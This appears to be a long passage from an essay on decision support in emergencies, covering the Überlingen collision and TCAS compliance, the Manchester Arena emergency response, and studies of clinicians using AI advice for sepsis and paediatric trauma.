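The Tupolev's crew had noticed the Boeing on their display more than two minutes before the collision, and the display showed that it was at the same altitude. They also saw its lights, but nobody can reliably judge another aircraft's height by eye on a dark night at that altitude.

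The instructor in command told the pilot to descend before the controller had finished speaking. When the order to climb came, the copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, said, "It says climb." The instructor replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction, which ended the discussion. He also told them the other aircraft was ahead to the right, when it was to the left, and the instructor apparently searched the wrong part of the sky.

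The Boeing's copilot had just left for the lavatory, and the captain followed the TCAS order alone. The crew couldn't report the descent at first because the controller and the Tupolev were using the frequency. By the time they did, the controller had turned back to the Airbus and didn't hear them. His radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds and didn't clearly show the Boeing descending until 8 seconds before the collision.

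Russia objected that the Boeing's crew could have heard the controller telling the Tupolev's crew to descend. The BFU considers that the Boeing's crew reacted correctly. The controller's first instruction was just ending when the captain received his own TCAS order, which then took all his attention. Even if he had understood the controller's message, he would have faced the same coordination game, because he would have had to guess whether the Tupolev's crew would obey the controller or their own TCAS unit.

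Either plan would probably have worked if both crews had followed it. The Tupolev descended about 1,100 feet, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level as the controller expected. Simulations by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the two TCAS orders would also have kept the aircraft safely apart. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS.

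The Tupolev's crew had much of the state information that the fireground hypothesis favours, but they didn't know that the Boeing had an order to descend. The BFU thinks the instructor may not have known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the opposite order. A display of the Boeing's order might have changed his mind, so this case doesn't show that information is useless. But he would have had to read it, understand it and reverse a descent already under way, all in about half a minute.

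### Was it a recommendation or an order?

The rules in 2002 did not settle which instruction the crew should obey. ICAO's flight procedures described TCAS as an aid and left pilots "full authority" to choose how to resolve a conflict. ICAO warned against manoeuvring opposite to a resolution advisory, but in a mainly technical document that pilots were less likely to consult. The manufacturer's guide called the system a backup to air traffic control, yet also told pilots to respond to it without delay.

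The Tupolev's manual was just as inconsistent. It put looking out of the window and following controllers' instructions first, and described TCAS as an additional instrument. The heading above the responses to TCAS called them a "recommendation to the crew", but another page prohibited manoeuvres in the opposite direction to the one TCAS instructed. A crew could reasonably conclude that it was free to refuse a climb, but not to descend. That distinction mattered because the Boeing would have passed safely below the Tupolev if the Tupolev had stayed level.

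Russia's rules of the air included another solution to the coordination game. If two aircraft were on a collision course at the same level, a pilot who saw the other on the left had to descend, and one who saw it on the right had to climb. Under that rule, the Tupolev would have descended and the Boeing would have climbed. The BFU judged that right-of-way rules played no practical part, since neither crew could assess the other's path by eye. Still, following a reasonable convention isn't enough to prevent a collision if the other crew is following a different one.

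In October 2002, the investigators recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow resolution advisories even when a controller gives a contrary instruction. They argued that a pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give." A controller might have a better view of the surrounding traffic, but he doesn't know which advisories the crews have received unless someone tells him. The other crew will also receive its advisory whatever he says.

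ICAO now requires pilots to follow the advisory unless a greater danger, such as high ground or a stall, threatens the aircraft, according to OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for flight crews and operations staff. Controllers must stop giving an aircraft separation instructions once they learn that it is responding to an advisory (*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2025).

### Changes to the software

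The units at Überlingen could reverse their orders if a crew did the opposite of what it was told, but only under strict conditions. One condition was that the aircraft had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. Both aircraft were descending at similar rates with less than 100 feet between them, so the units did not reverse their orders.

EUROCONTROL's specialists had developed a modification before the accident. In their simulation, it produced a reversal that would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had followed it. Version 7.1, whose standard came out in 2008, included new reversal logic that detects when two aircraft are both climbing or both descending with little vertical distance between them.

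Version 7.1 also replaced the order "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off", because some pilots had responded to the old order by climbing or descending faster when they should have slowed their climb or descent. Leveling off is sometimes a larger change than the situation requires, but according to the FAA, the designers accepted this to make the meaning clear.

### How often pilots obey

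Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace to check how pilots respond to resolution advisories. In *What's Going On Up There?*, a summary of the research covering nine million flight hours, they report that pilots followed only 38% of advisories. In 58% of cases, pilots either did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots were still flying almost a third of advisories incorrectly.

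IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international federations of controllers and pilots, reports that 34% of the pilots flew opposite to the order. For climb and descend orders alone, FlightGlobal reports that opposite reactions reached 22% and that compliance never exceeded 30%. About half of the pilots failed to reach the required vertical speed.

Disobedience on this scale could undo much of the coordination. Suppose two crews receive opposite orders and each has an independent 22% chance of going the wrong way. The chance that exactly one does so, sending both aircraft in the same direction, is 2 × 0.22 × 0.78, or about 34%. If both crews chose at random, it would be 50%, so disobedience would remove about two thirds of the advantage of orders over random choice. The real danger is smaller, because many pilots correct themselves and aircraft moving in the same direction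 often miss anyway. EUROCONTROL concedes that its study is not well suited to measuring the effect on safety.

Other methods show higher compliance. EUROCONTROL's earlier work with pilots' reports estimated that about 11% of advisories were not followed. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found full compliance in 68% of simulator runs. Pilots may overlook their own mistakes when reporting, and they probably expect an alert in a simulator. Radar avoids both problems but can't show what a pilot was thinking, and *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* notes that the study did not look into pilots' reasons.

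FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation mentions reluctance to depart from a controller's clearance and fear of later scrutiny by the regulator as reasons pilots may not follow an advisory. Training is another problem. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, about 5% of pilots involved in cases where crews did not follow an advisory had received no TCAS training in the previous five years. Pilots practise the more demanding advisories, such as a climb through the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30% of the time.

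A pilot may also refuse the order for reasons that make sense in classical decision theory. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* points out that a pilot who thinks a collision is unlikely can avoid the loss from manoeuvring by ignoring the alarm. If an unnecessary manoeuvre were a loss of 1 and a collision a loss of 1,000,000, ignoring the order would be worthwhile only if the pilot thought the chance of a collision was below one in a million. A pilot who believes the other aircraft is safely clear may be that confident, but could be looking at the wrong aircraft. The pilot may also forget that the other crew's order is based on both crews complying.

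More information may not make pilots more likely to follow an advisory. In Pritchett and Fleming's simulator study, a training programme had a significant effect on compliance, but changes to the traffic display did not. Letting the aircraft respond automatically increased full compliance, but made compliance much worse for climbs through the other aircraft's altitude. Airbus offers a less drastic function that uses the autopilot and flight guidance to help crews fly the advisory.

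### When an order is the better choice

Orders suit collision avoidance unusually well. TCAS II uses only vertical manoeuvres, so designers can decide in advance what each order should require, and pilots can practise a small set of responses. The crew has about half a minute at most to respond, and every second spent interpreting a display reduces the separation they can achieve.

Even when pilots have few options and little time, an order works better than information only if it is reliable enough. Pilots in the icing experiments also had to choose quickly between two opposite procedures, but their aid was wrong too often. TCAS II has a much easier sensing problem, because transponders report altitude directly. Safety studies cited by the FAA estimated that the system would reduce near-collisions by more than 90%, although it would also cause a few. These estimates depend on pilots responding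 as the designers expect.

The need to coordinate makes the case for an order much stronger. An order to a pilot acting alone helps only if it is better than the pilot's own judgement. But two crews who choose up or down independently, with no reason to expect different choices, do no better than a coin toss, so even an imperfect system can improve on their judgement. One system has to take priority, however. The Tupolev's crew received orders from two sources, and either could have prevented the collision if both crews had obeyed it.

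An order also works best when the crew has little information that the system lacks. At night and at high altitude, the Tupolev's crew could add almost nothing to the altitude readings. Crews can add more near the ground, because TCAS II doesn't account for every hill or obstacle. The system therefore gives no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet, and its voice alerts stay silent while a ground-proximity or windshear warning sounds. It also offers no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder, so the crew still has to look out of the window.

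## Manchester Arena, 2017: an emergency without a familiar pattern

Police, ambulance and fire commanders at a terrorist attack depend on each other's choices, as do the crews of two airliners on a collision course. The crews have equipment that gives them compatible instructions, but the commanders have to co-ordinate by phone and radio, in a kind of emergency that few of them ever face. On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people and physically injured 237 in the City Room, a foyer between Manchester Arena and Victoria railway station. The fire service took more than two hours to arrive.

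The Manchester Arena Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Sir John Saunders, examined the emergency response in the second volume of its report (2022). Investigators checked many of the times in the volume's chronology against the evidence, so its account relies less on memory than the fireground interviews did.

### What people at the arena knew

The bomb exploded at 22:31. Sixteen minutes later the police declared Operation Plato, the national response to a marauding terrorist attack, in which attackers move about killing people. By then, officers in the City Room had good reason to think that no such attack was under way.

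| Time | At the arena | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 22:40 | – | The fire service sends its crews to a station three miles from the arena |
| 22:43 | Firearms officers make a quick check of the City Room | – |
| 22:47 | The police commander for the scene enters the City Room | Inspector Dale Sexton declares Operation Plato |
| 22:53 | The first paramedic enters | – |
| 22:54 | The paramedic reports to ambulance control | The first fire crew reaches the distant station |
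| 23:15 | Two more paramedics enter | Police tell an ambulance commander that it was a suicide bombing and not a shooting |
| 23:39 | The last living casualty leaves the City Room | – |
| 00:18 | – | Police tell the same ambulance commander about Operation Plato |
| 00:36 | The first fire engine arrives | – |

One of the injured, Andrea Bradbury, had retired from counter-terrorism policing two months earlier. She knew at once that a bomb had gone off and never thought anyone was shooting. She phoned an on-call counter-terrorism officer in Lancashire three times because she thought senior officers needed to know there had been a single explosion.

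Firearms officers soon established that there were no armed terrorists in the City Room, and they guarded its entrances. These officers, the police commander in the room and the first paramedic all thought rescuers could work there without special protection. The inquiry found that nobody asked the commander or the firearms officers for their views.

They were right, but could not have been certain. Bradbury had worried about a second bomb, and a police explosives dog entered the room at 23:47, after the last living casualty had left.

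### A commander with too many jobs

Sexton was the force duty officer of Greater Manchester Police, the inspector who runs the first response to a major emergency. He heard about the attack at 22:34 and immediately became both the tactical and the strategic commander. Six minutes later he also took on tactical and strategic command of the armed officers. After false reports of gunshots, he declared Operation Plato. The inquiry considered this decision correct, but Sexton did not tell the ambulance and fire services about it, although the force's plan required him to.

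Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response 'overburdened by number of tasks'* (2022) reports the inquiry's explanation that Sexton overlooked telling the other services about the declaration because he had too much to do. By 22:57 he was struggling to perform all his roles, and few people could reach him by phone. Sexton told the inquiry that he had not been overwhelmed and had deliberately kept the declaration from the other services because he feared they would not send people into the City Room, but Saunders concluded that he was overburdened.

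The force already knew about this risk. In May 2016, a mock attack on a Manchester shopping centre had overwhelmed the duty officer. That year, a government inspector told an assistant chief constable that the problem needed urgent attention. By the night of the bombing, the force also had three different plans for Operation Plato, and officers in vital roles disagreed about which one to follow.

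### Why the fire engines drove away

The fire service's control room heard about the explosion at 22:34 and called Station Manager Andrew Berry, the duty officer for liaison with the other services, at 22:40. Berry assumed early on that terrorists were still on the move. A police inspector at the scene had suggested meeting at the cathedral car park near the arena, but Berry chose Philips Park fire station. The Independent's *Mobilising miles from scene ‘led to fire crews arriving two hours later’* quotes the inquiry's finding that crews from Manchester Central fire station drove away from the attack, past ambulances going the other way.

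Berry was effectively in charge of the fire service's response while he drove 20 miles from home, and he got lost because of traffic diversions. He reached Philips Park at 23:40, one minute after the last living casualty left the City Room. Other senior fire officers were reluctant to intervene. Saunders called this an aversion "not to danger but to stepping outside of their role". Group Manager Ben Levy took command at 23:45, and the first fire engine reached the arena 51 minutes later.

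Even then, officers were getting contradictory information. At 00:15 a police commander told a fire liaison officer at police headquarters that Operation Plato was in force. In the same minute, Levy asked the fire control room whether the police had declared it and was told no. ITV News' *Arena inquiry* (2021) reports that firefighters entered the station at 00:49, and that the service took six minutes on average to reach an incident.

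The inquiry blamed others besides Berry. Sexton's unavailability mattered a great deal, but Saunders thought an entire fire service should not stall because one person did not answer the phone. Control room staff knew that police and ambulance crews were going to the arena, but failed to act on the obvious difference from the fire service's own approach.

### Three paramedics and no stretchers

Patrick Ennis was the only paramedic to enter the City Room in the first 44 minutes. Two more, from a team that trains for hazardous areas, followed at 23:15. Other paramedics treated the injured on the station concourse, but nobody brought stretchers from the ambulances to the City Room. Police officers, arena staff and members of the public carried people out on advertising hoardings, crowd barriers and tables.

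Saunders rejected the suggestion that the crews were afraid. The firefighters who gave evidence were angry that they hadn't been there, and he was satisfied that more paramedics would have gone in if a commander had asked them. But some commanders were unwilling to put other people at risk, and they judged that risk without hearing from the police in the room.

The inquiry concluded that John Atkinson, one of those who died, would probably have survived if the response had been better. He left the City Room on a makeshift stretcher at 23:17 and reached hospital at 00:06, 95 minutes after the explosion. The inquiry found a remote possibility that eight-year-old Saffie-Rose Roussos could have survived, and no possibility for the other 20.

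### Deliberating between bad options

Psychologists have offered a further explanation for the delays. *Decision inertia* (Alison, Power and colleagues, 2015) describes how people fail to act when they struggle to choose between options that seem equally bad. They keep deliberating, although more thought is unlikely to make the choice easier and waiting does harm.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a commander can send unprotected paramedics into a room or have the police officers already there carry the injured out untreated. On a scale where higher numbers are worse, sending the paramedics has a loss of 60 if an attacker is still nearby and 5 if not. Relying on the police has a loss of 30 either way. If p is the chance that an attacker is nearby, sending the paramedics is better when

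60 × p + 5 × (1 − p) < 30

This holds when p is below about 0.45. A commander who puts the chance at 0.2 expects a loss of 16 and should send the paramedics. The commander doesn't need to work out whether the chance is 0.15 or 0.3, because the choice would be the same. If every ten minutes of delay adds 5 to the loss, a commander who takes half an hour and then sends the paramedics expects a loss of 31, which is slightly worse than choosing the inferior option immediately.

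But seeking information isn't always a symptom of inertia. When the chance is 0.6, sending the paramedics has an expected loss of 38, so the commander should rely on the police. A call to an officer in the room is well worth a minute's delay, because it might lower the estimate to 0.1 and the expected loss to 10.5.

Alison and colleagues studied a two-day exercise in which 194 people from 14 agencies responded to a simulated plane crash. They analysed how often participants communicated, with whom and about what, and five experts identified the turning points. Communication between agencies decreased when a decision had no deadline, involved several agencies and lacked a clear overall goal. Participants then focused on sharing information within their own agency and sought information they didn't need, which delayed discussion and action.

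A deadline might have helped people in this exercise to stop deliberating, whereas much of the research on emergencies treats time pressure as the problem. But this was a single exercise, and nobody varied the deadlines, goals or number of agencies separately. Decisions that involve many agencies and have no deadline may also be harder in other ways.

Nicola Power applied the idea to the bombing in *What psychology tells us about the failure of the emergency services*, published in The Conversation. Before 2017, Power and colleagues had asked 13 teams of commanders from several agencies whether to send non-specialist responders into a high-risk zone during a simulated terrorist attack. Only four teams sent them in, and many deliberated for a long time. Power suggests that commanders all wanted to save lives but understood that goal differently, with police wanting to stop the attacker, paramedics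 to treat casualties, and fire officers to have safe procedures in place first.

This is Power's interpretation, not a finding of the inquiry, and it fits only some of what happened. Berry sent his crews to Philips Park quickly, so his mistake looks less like inertia than like a recognition-primed decision that started from the wrong pattern. The long wait that followed is closer to inertia, but the inquiry attributes it mainly to missing information and to officers who didn't want to take over someone else's role. The simulation does suggest that Sexton's stated fear was realistic. Commanders who hear that a marauding attack is under way may well hold their people back.

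### When to trust intuition

Daniel Kahneman had studied the errors of intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein, of the fireground study, had spent decades describing its successes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) examined where their views differed and found that they largely agreed. Skilled intuition needs an environment in which certain cues are reliably associated with certain outcomes. The person must also have had the chance to learn these regularities through long practice with feedback. Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, because people can feel equally sure when neither condition holds.

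Routine fires meet both conditions fairly well. Smoke, heat and water behave predictably, and officers attend many fires. The commander at the plastics factory could tell within a minute that his water wasn't reaching the heart of the fire, but officers get worse feedback on their choice of plan.

An attack meets neither condition for reliable intuition about where the attackers are or what they will do next. Attackers choose their own methods and can change them to surprise the police. Most commanders never face such an attack, so they can't learn much from practice. Other parts of the same emergency are more regular. A paramedic who has treated many bleeding patients can rely on intuition about a wound in the City Room, even without comparable experience of judging whether there is a second bomb.

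Commanders had one pattern to draw on that night, the marauding attack in their plans and exercises, but few of them could have learned from real incidents when it applied. Having a pattern without that experience may be more dangerous than having none. The chiefs at the burning oil pumping station knew they didn't understand their fire and kept looking for help, whereas Berry had an explanation that seemed to justify keeping his crews away.

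Exercises can provide some of the missing practice, but they teach people the regularities their designers put in. They also help only if someone acts on the results. The 2016 exercise gave Greater Manchester Police accurate feedback about the duty officer's workload a year before the bombing.

### The Joint Decision Model

The UK's emergency services are supposed to work together under the Joint Emergency Services Interoperability Principles, or JESIP. JESIP (2018) lists five: commanders should meet at a single safe place near the scene, communicate in plain English, agree which service leads, assess the risk together and build shared situation awareness. For the last of these they use the Joint Decision Model, a cycle of five stages around the common aim of saving lives and reducing harm. At Manchester, it would have raised these questions:

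| Stage | Question at the arena | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information and intelligence | Is anyone still attacking people? | Officers in the City Room knew a good deal, but other services didn't hear it |
| Assess the risks and develop a working strategy | Can unprotected rescuers work there? | Each service judged this separately |
| Consider powers, policies and procedures | Which plan applies? | The police had three plans for Operation Plato |
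| Identify options and contingencies | Send everyone, only specialists, or nobody? | Three paramedics went in, and no firefighters |
| Take action and review what happened | Has the help arrived? | Most responders didn't notice that the fire service was missing |

The fourth stage resembles classical decision theory but requires much less. Under the doctrine, commanders should ask whether an option is suitable, feasible and acceptable. These are yes-or-no tests, so a commander can use them for satisficing or screening.

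Experienced commanders could therefore follow the model without comparing options at length. In simulated major incidents, groups of senior officials rarely considered alternatives. Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) found that some of these groups explored information but did not use it. This tendency was related to how often a group moved on to critical decisions, such as evacuating people.

Power argues that the model may reinforce the divisions between services, because its shared aim hides their different priorities. The concern is reasonable, but the Manchester response hardly tested it, because commanders didn't meet in one place and communication between the services was ineffective. The services proposed or used at least five meeting places in about the first 20 minutes: the cathedral car park, another car park, two fire stations and the street outside the arena. Saunders at one point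 suggested abandoning JESIP, but every witness told him that its principles were still the best way to help the injured, and he recommended more and better practice.

### A brief check on the first idea

A shorter alternative starts from how commanders already decide. In the helmet-camera study, they went straight from assessing a situation to acting. Cohen-Hatton and Honey (2015), in *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes in Virtual and Simulated Fire and Rescue Environments*, taught some commanders to apply "decision controls" to the action they had in mind by asking what it was meant to achieve, what its likely results were, and whether the benefit justified the risk.

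The researchers compared this training with standard training in three experiments. The first used a house fire, a road collision and a burning skip in a virtual environment. The second recreated these incidents on a training ground. In the third, commanders and their crews fought a real fire in a building used for live training. In every experiment, commanders with the standard training tended to go directly from gathering information to acting. Those who had learned the decision controls were more likely to form an explicit plan and anticipate how the situation would develop.

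These are good results for a few short questions, and they are more convincing because they were repeated in increasingly realistic settings. An explicit plan is also easier to share with a crew. But the experiments measured how commanders decided, and didn't establish that the commanders saved more people or put out fires sooner. The incidents were also familiar kinds, where a commander's first idea is usually worth checking.

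At an ordinary fire, the decision controls add a useful check to a recognition-primed decision without requiring a second option. At an attack, a commander can answer all three questions sensibly but from a false assumption. If terrorists had still been moving through the streets, keeping fire crews three miles away would have protected the crews, and the benefit might have justified the delay. The controls don't directly include the question Berry needed, which was what he would expect to see if he were wrong, such as ambulances driving towards the arena.

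The Joint Decision Model is better suited to this problem because its first two stages deal with the situation and its last stage returns to it. But it requires people who are already overloaded to find time to talk to each other. Responders can use the two methods together, building a shared picture with the model and checking the action that follows with the decision controls.

### What support would have helped

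Sharing live information between the services would probably have helped most. One minute after entering the City Room, Ennis sent ambulance control a METHANE message, a standard report on whether there is a major incident, its exact location and type, the hazards, access, the number of casualties, and the emergency services present or needed. The first fire crew arrived at Philips Park in that same minute. If the fire commander had seen Ennis's message on a common log, along with the positions of police officers and ambulances, he would have had strong evidence against his picture of the attack without anyone having to reach Sexton by phone.

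In such a log, the words "Operation Plato" alone might have kept more rescuers away, as Sexton said he feared. A report that armed officers were guarding the doors and unprotected police were working inside would have let commanders judge the risk themselves. The naval display involved a similar choice between the computer's "threat" label and a plot of the aircraft's altitude.

The technology for sharing some of this already existed. At 23:58, 87 minutes after the explosion, police operators tried a proposed radio channel for the control rooms of all the services to find out who was listening, and the fire control room answered.

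Preset triggers could have limited the delay even without better information. For example, a rule might send fire crews to join the other services if they have heard nothing from the police within ten minutes. The fire control room alerted Manchester Central fire station at 22:38. With a ten-minute limit and the usual six-minute journey, a crew would have reached the arena at about 22:54, 45 minutes before the last living casualty left the City Room. A rule like this also sets a deadline, which many decisions in the plane crash exercise lacked.

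But false information can set off a trigger, as mistaken reports of gunshots did with Operation Plato, a preset plan. Triggers that make people share information or meet are safer than those that keep them apart, because they do less harm when the alarm is false. Automatically announcing an Operation Plato declaration to every service would also work whichever account of Sexton's silence is correct, because it wouldn't depend on his memory or judgement.

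An option display would have helped less with the main decision. Commanders knew they could send people in or hold them back, and a ranking of those choices would have depended on the same faulty estimate of the risk. A ranking based on the assumption of a marauding attack might have put waiting first.

A simple list of resources could still have helped with getting casualties out. Firefighters had stretchers suitable for the City Room and knew how to use them, but most police and ambulance staff didn't notice that the firefighters were absent. Asking the fire service to carry casualties was an option people overlooked, like the rope at the overpass. The fireground hypothesis therefore holds up well for the decision to enter the room, but less well for the choice of how to get people out.

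### Changes up to 2026

The fire service has adopted some of these remedies. In his *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry*, Russel apologised for a response that was "wholly inadequate and totally ineffective". Crews now go to the scene automatically, the services have a shared radio channel, and a fire liaison officer works beside the police force duty officer. The first change is a preset trigger, and the other two help the services share information about the state of the incident.

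Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service says that all its officers from station manager upwards took JESIP training between October 2018 and June 2021. In early 2019 it took part in eight exercises with other agencies. It says the JESIP principles worked well, but the exercises showed that radio communication and bringing commanders together needed further improvement. Greater Manchester Police's *Statement in response to Manchester Arena Inquiry Volume Two Report* (2022) describes reforms to its control room and tests of communication with the other services.

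These are the services' own accounts, and an expected exercise is an easier test than a sudden attack. Besides training, the inquiry recommended that the local services review each other's major incident plans at least every six months, and it required several organisations to report on their progress.

Evidence from another police force suggests that the problem persists. In June 2023 a man killed three people in Nottingham and drove a van into three others, and Nottinghamshire Police declared Operation Plato. Emms (2026) reports from the Nottingham Inquiry, a public inquiry into the attacks, that the response inspector at the scene was "completely in the dark". At a hearing in March 2026, the inquiry examined a log entry that was supposed to be a METHANE message. The entry referred to at least five "units" where it should have given the number and severity of casualties. The witness thought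 this might have been a typing error for five casualties.

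## AI advice on sepsis and in ambulances

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, affects about 49 million people a year and kills about 11 million. Intensive-care doctors treat it regularly, whereas few commanders ever face an attack like the one at Manchester Arena. Hospitals keep detailed records of sepsis patients, so researchers have been able to train AI systems on those records and study which kinds of support doctors use.

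### Deciding before the test results arrive

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* why sepsis is hard to diagnose. A patient can die within a few hours of the first symptoms, but a blood culture, the standard test, takes at least eight hours. The early signs are vague. Low blood pressure, for example, can also come from a failing liver. Doctors must also predict whether a patient who doesn't have sepsis yet will develop it in the next few hours.

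Clinicians treat sepsis with antibiotics, intravenous fluids, and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Any of these can harm a patient who doesn't need it. Extra fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm. Still, a clinician interviewed by Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, thought that delay was "probably much more detrimental than being heavy handed up front".

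Suppose, with invented figures, that leaving sepsis untreated is a loss of 20 and treating someone without it is a loss of 2. If p is the chance of sepsis, the doctor should treat when 20 × p is greater than 2 × (1 − p), or when p is above about 9%. In a patient with a weak heart, unnecessary fluid might be a loss of 10, which would raise the threshold to about 33%. At a risk of 20%, the doctor should therefore treat the first patient but wait with the second, so a risk score alone isn't enough to decide on treatment.

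AI tools for sepsis differ in how much of this they leave to the doctor:

| What the tool supplies | Example | What the doctor still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risk alarm | "High risk of sepsis" | Whether to believe it and what to do |
| Evidence | The signs that raise or lower the risk | What the signs mean together |
| Forecast | The risk over the next four hours | Whether to act now or wait |
| Suggested test | "Measure lactate" | Whether to order it and how to use the result |
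| Recommended treatment | "Give fluid, no vasopressor" | Whether to accept, change or refuse it |

The alarm, the evidence and the forecast are state information, although an alarm, like the icing display, already includes a diagnosis. A tool that lists several treatments is an option display.

### An alarm that came after the diagnosis

Zhang and colleagues interviewed five doctors and a nurse who had used a sepsis alarm made by Epic, a supplier of electronic hospital records. All six ignored it. Their main complaint was that it came too late. The software needs vital signs and laboratory results, and few of these are in the record when a patient arrives. An experienced doctor may suspect sepsis at that point and start treatment. One emergency doctor estimated that relying on the alarm would put the department three to four hours behind.

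The alarm also interrupted staff who had already acted on the problem, because hospital policy required them to respond even if the patient was receiving antibiotics. Emergency doctors were already interrupted more than 20 times an hour, according to one of them, and false alarms became "noise in the background".

Zhang and colleagues put the false positive rate at 87%, which seems to mean that 87 of every 100 alarms were false. Even a fairly good alarm can be wrong this often when few patients have the condition. If 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, an alarm that detects 80% of the cases and wrongly flags 10% of the other patients will go off for 16 patients with sepsis and 98 without, so only 14% of its alarms will be correct.

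Clinicians did accept two other sepsis alarms, Sepsis Watch and TREWS, in the hospitals that adopted them, according to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023).

The clinicians in Zhang's study wanted help earlier in their reasoning, while they were forming hypotheses and gathering data. The researchers built a prototype called SepsisLab, which forecasts a patient's risk over the next four hours and shows the uncertainty around the forecast as a shaded range. It also lists the five missing laboratory tests that would reduce that uncertainty most. Before ordering a test, a doctor can select it to see how its result might change the forecast.

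Six clinicians tried the prototype and liked it, but the researchers did not measure whether it improved the clinicians' decisions. Another weakness is that the prototype ranks tests by how much they reduce uncertainty. Like a reading on the Space Shuttle consoles, a test result matters only if it could change the action. A test that narrows the estimated risk from 70–99% to 90–95% reduces uncertainty a great deal, but the doctor would treat the patient either way.

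### Accepting part of a recommendation

Sivaraman and colleagues' 2023 study looked at treatment recommendations from a tool that used the AI Clinician. This model sorts patients into 750 states and estimates which of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses gives the best chance of survival for each state. Twenty-four intensive-care clinicians thought aloud while deciding how to treat four patients from real records, and they received the AI's advice for three of those patients.

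The clinicians chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time, and would have done so 33% of the time without seeing its advice. Explanations made them more confident but no more likely to agree with the AI. Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout, three always accepted or rejected it as a whole, and two accepted at least some of it every time. The other twelve did what the researchers call negotiating. They might accept the fluid but not the vasopressor, change the dose, or give the fluid first and wait to see whether it worked.

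Negotiating looks a lot like mental simulation, except that a machine suggested the action. The clinicians treated the AI's recommendation much as the lieutenant at the overpass treated his first idea. Counting how often people "follow" an AI leaves out this kind of use, because a doctor who changes half of a recommendation has still used it.

For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman and colleagues watched six intensive-care teams at work and then had 25 doctors in specialist training think aloud about four difficult cases. The researchers varied what the AI showed, from unusual features of the case to what other doctors had done for similar patients.

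Mentioning a treatment could prompt doctors to consider it. One patient, a man in his seventies, may have been carrying too much fluid. Of the 19 doctors whose screens mentioned diuretics, which remove fluid, 12 considered them and nine of those prescribed them. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them. The numbers are small, but this is the best evidence so far that a display can suggest an option an expert has missed, like the rope at the overpass. The result doesn't show that diuretics were the better choice, and the doctor who treated the real patient had not given them.

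Doctors responded differently when the AI showed evidence. For another patient, the screen flagged a history of heart-valve disease, which is a reason to limit fluid. Four of the five doctors who saw this looked further, found that a recent scan showed no valve disease, and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six doctors without AI was willing to give her more than a litre.

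Several doctors wanted such prompts only after they had formed their own impression. They also saw little use for AI in the first hours of treatment, when guidelines already call for antibiotics and fluids at the first suspicion of sepsis. They were more interested in help with later choices on which experts disagree, such as how much fluid to give or when to stop a drug.

### One treatment, several options or none

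*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on these choices. The researchers randomly assigned 228 critical care physicians in the United States to see AI advice giving one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. Each physician treated four to six complex patients, one of them without AI, choosing from at least 14 treatments. Five specialists had rated every treatment beforehand without seeing the AI's advice.

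| Advice | Chose a top-rated treatment | Expected if they had always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Only the difference between the recommended treatment and the options to avoid was statistically significant. The recommendation's leads over no AI and over the options to consider could be due to chance. Even so, physicians with a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself.

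Clinicians dealt with poor AI advice mostly by adjusting it. They often chose a similar treatment, such as the same amount of fluid with a different vasopressor plan, and these changes usually improved on the advice. They also sometimes relied on the AI too much. They chose exactly the treatment it recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% when they decided without AI, and the increase was not clearly larger for good advice than for poor advice.

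Several physicians, most of whom had seen a single recommendation, said the AI had made them think harder about the patient. Physicians who saw several options more often complained of confusion. One wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." A single concrete proposal may be easier to test against a patient than three conflicting ones.

This fits the fireground hypothesis, but the option display in the emergency dispatch experiment brought a large benefit. The quality of the options may explain the difference, since the dispatch display covered every possible choice and the sepsis display showed only two or three treatments, often not the best ones. Sivaraman and colleagues report no time limit, and the physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case, so the sepsis experiment is weak evidence about decisions that must be made in seconds.

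### Injured children and a countdown clock

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) did set a time limit. Thirty-five surgeons, emergency doctors and other trauma staff from six US health systems decided whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. For each of 12 cases based on real patients, they heard a report lasting about a minute and a half, then had another 30 seconds to answer.

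Each participant had no AI help in three cases. In three more, a screen gathered the findings as they came in and highlighted abnormal values and changes over time. In the remaining six, the screen also gave recommendations once the report ended. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

| Support | Accuracy of answers settled during the report | Accuracy of answers settled afterwards |
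|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 55% |
| Information | 55% | 65% |
| Information and recommendations | 64% | 68% |

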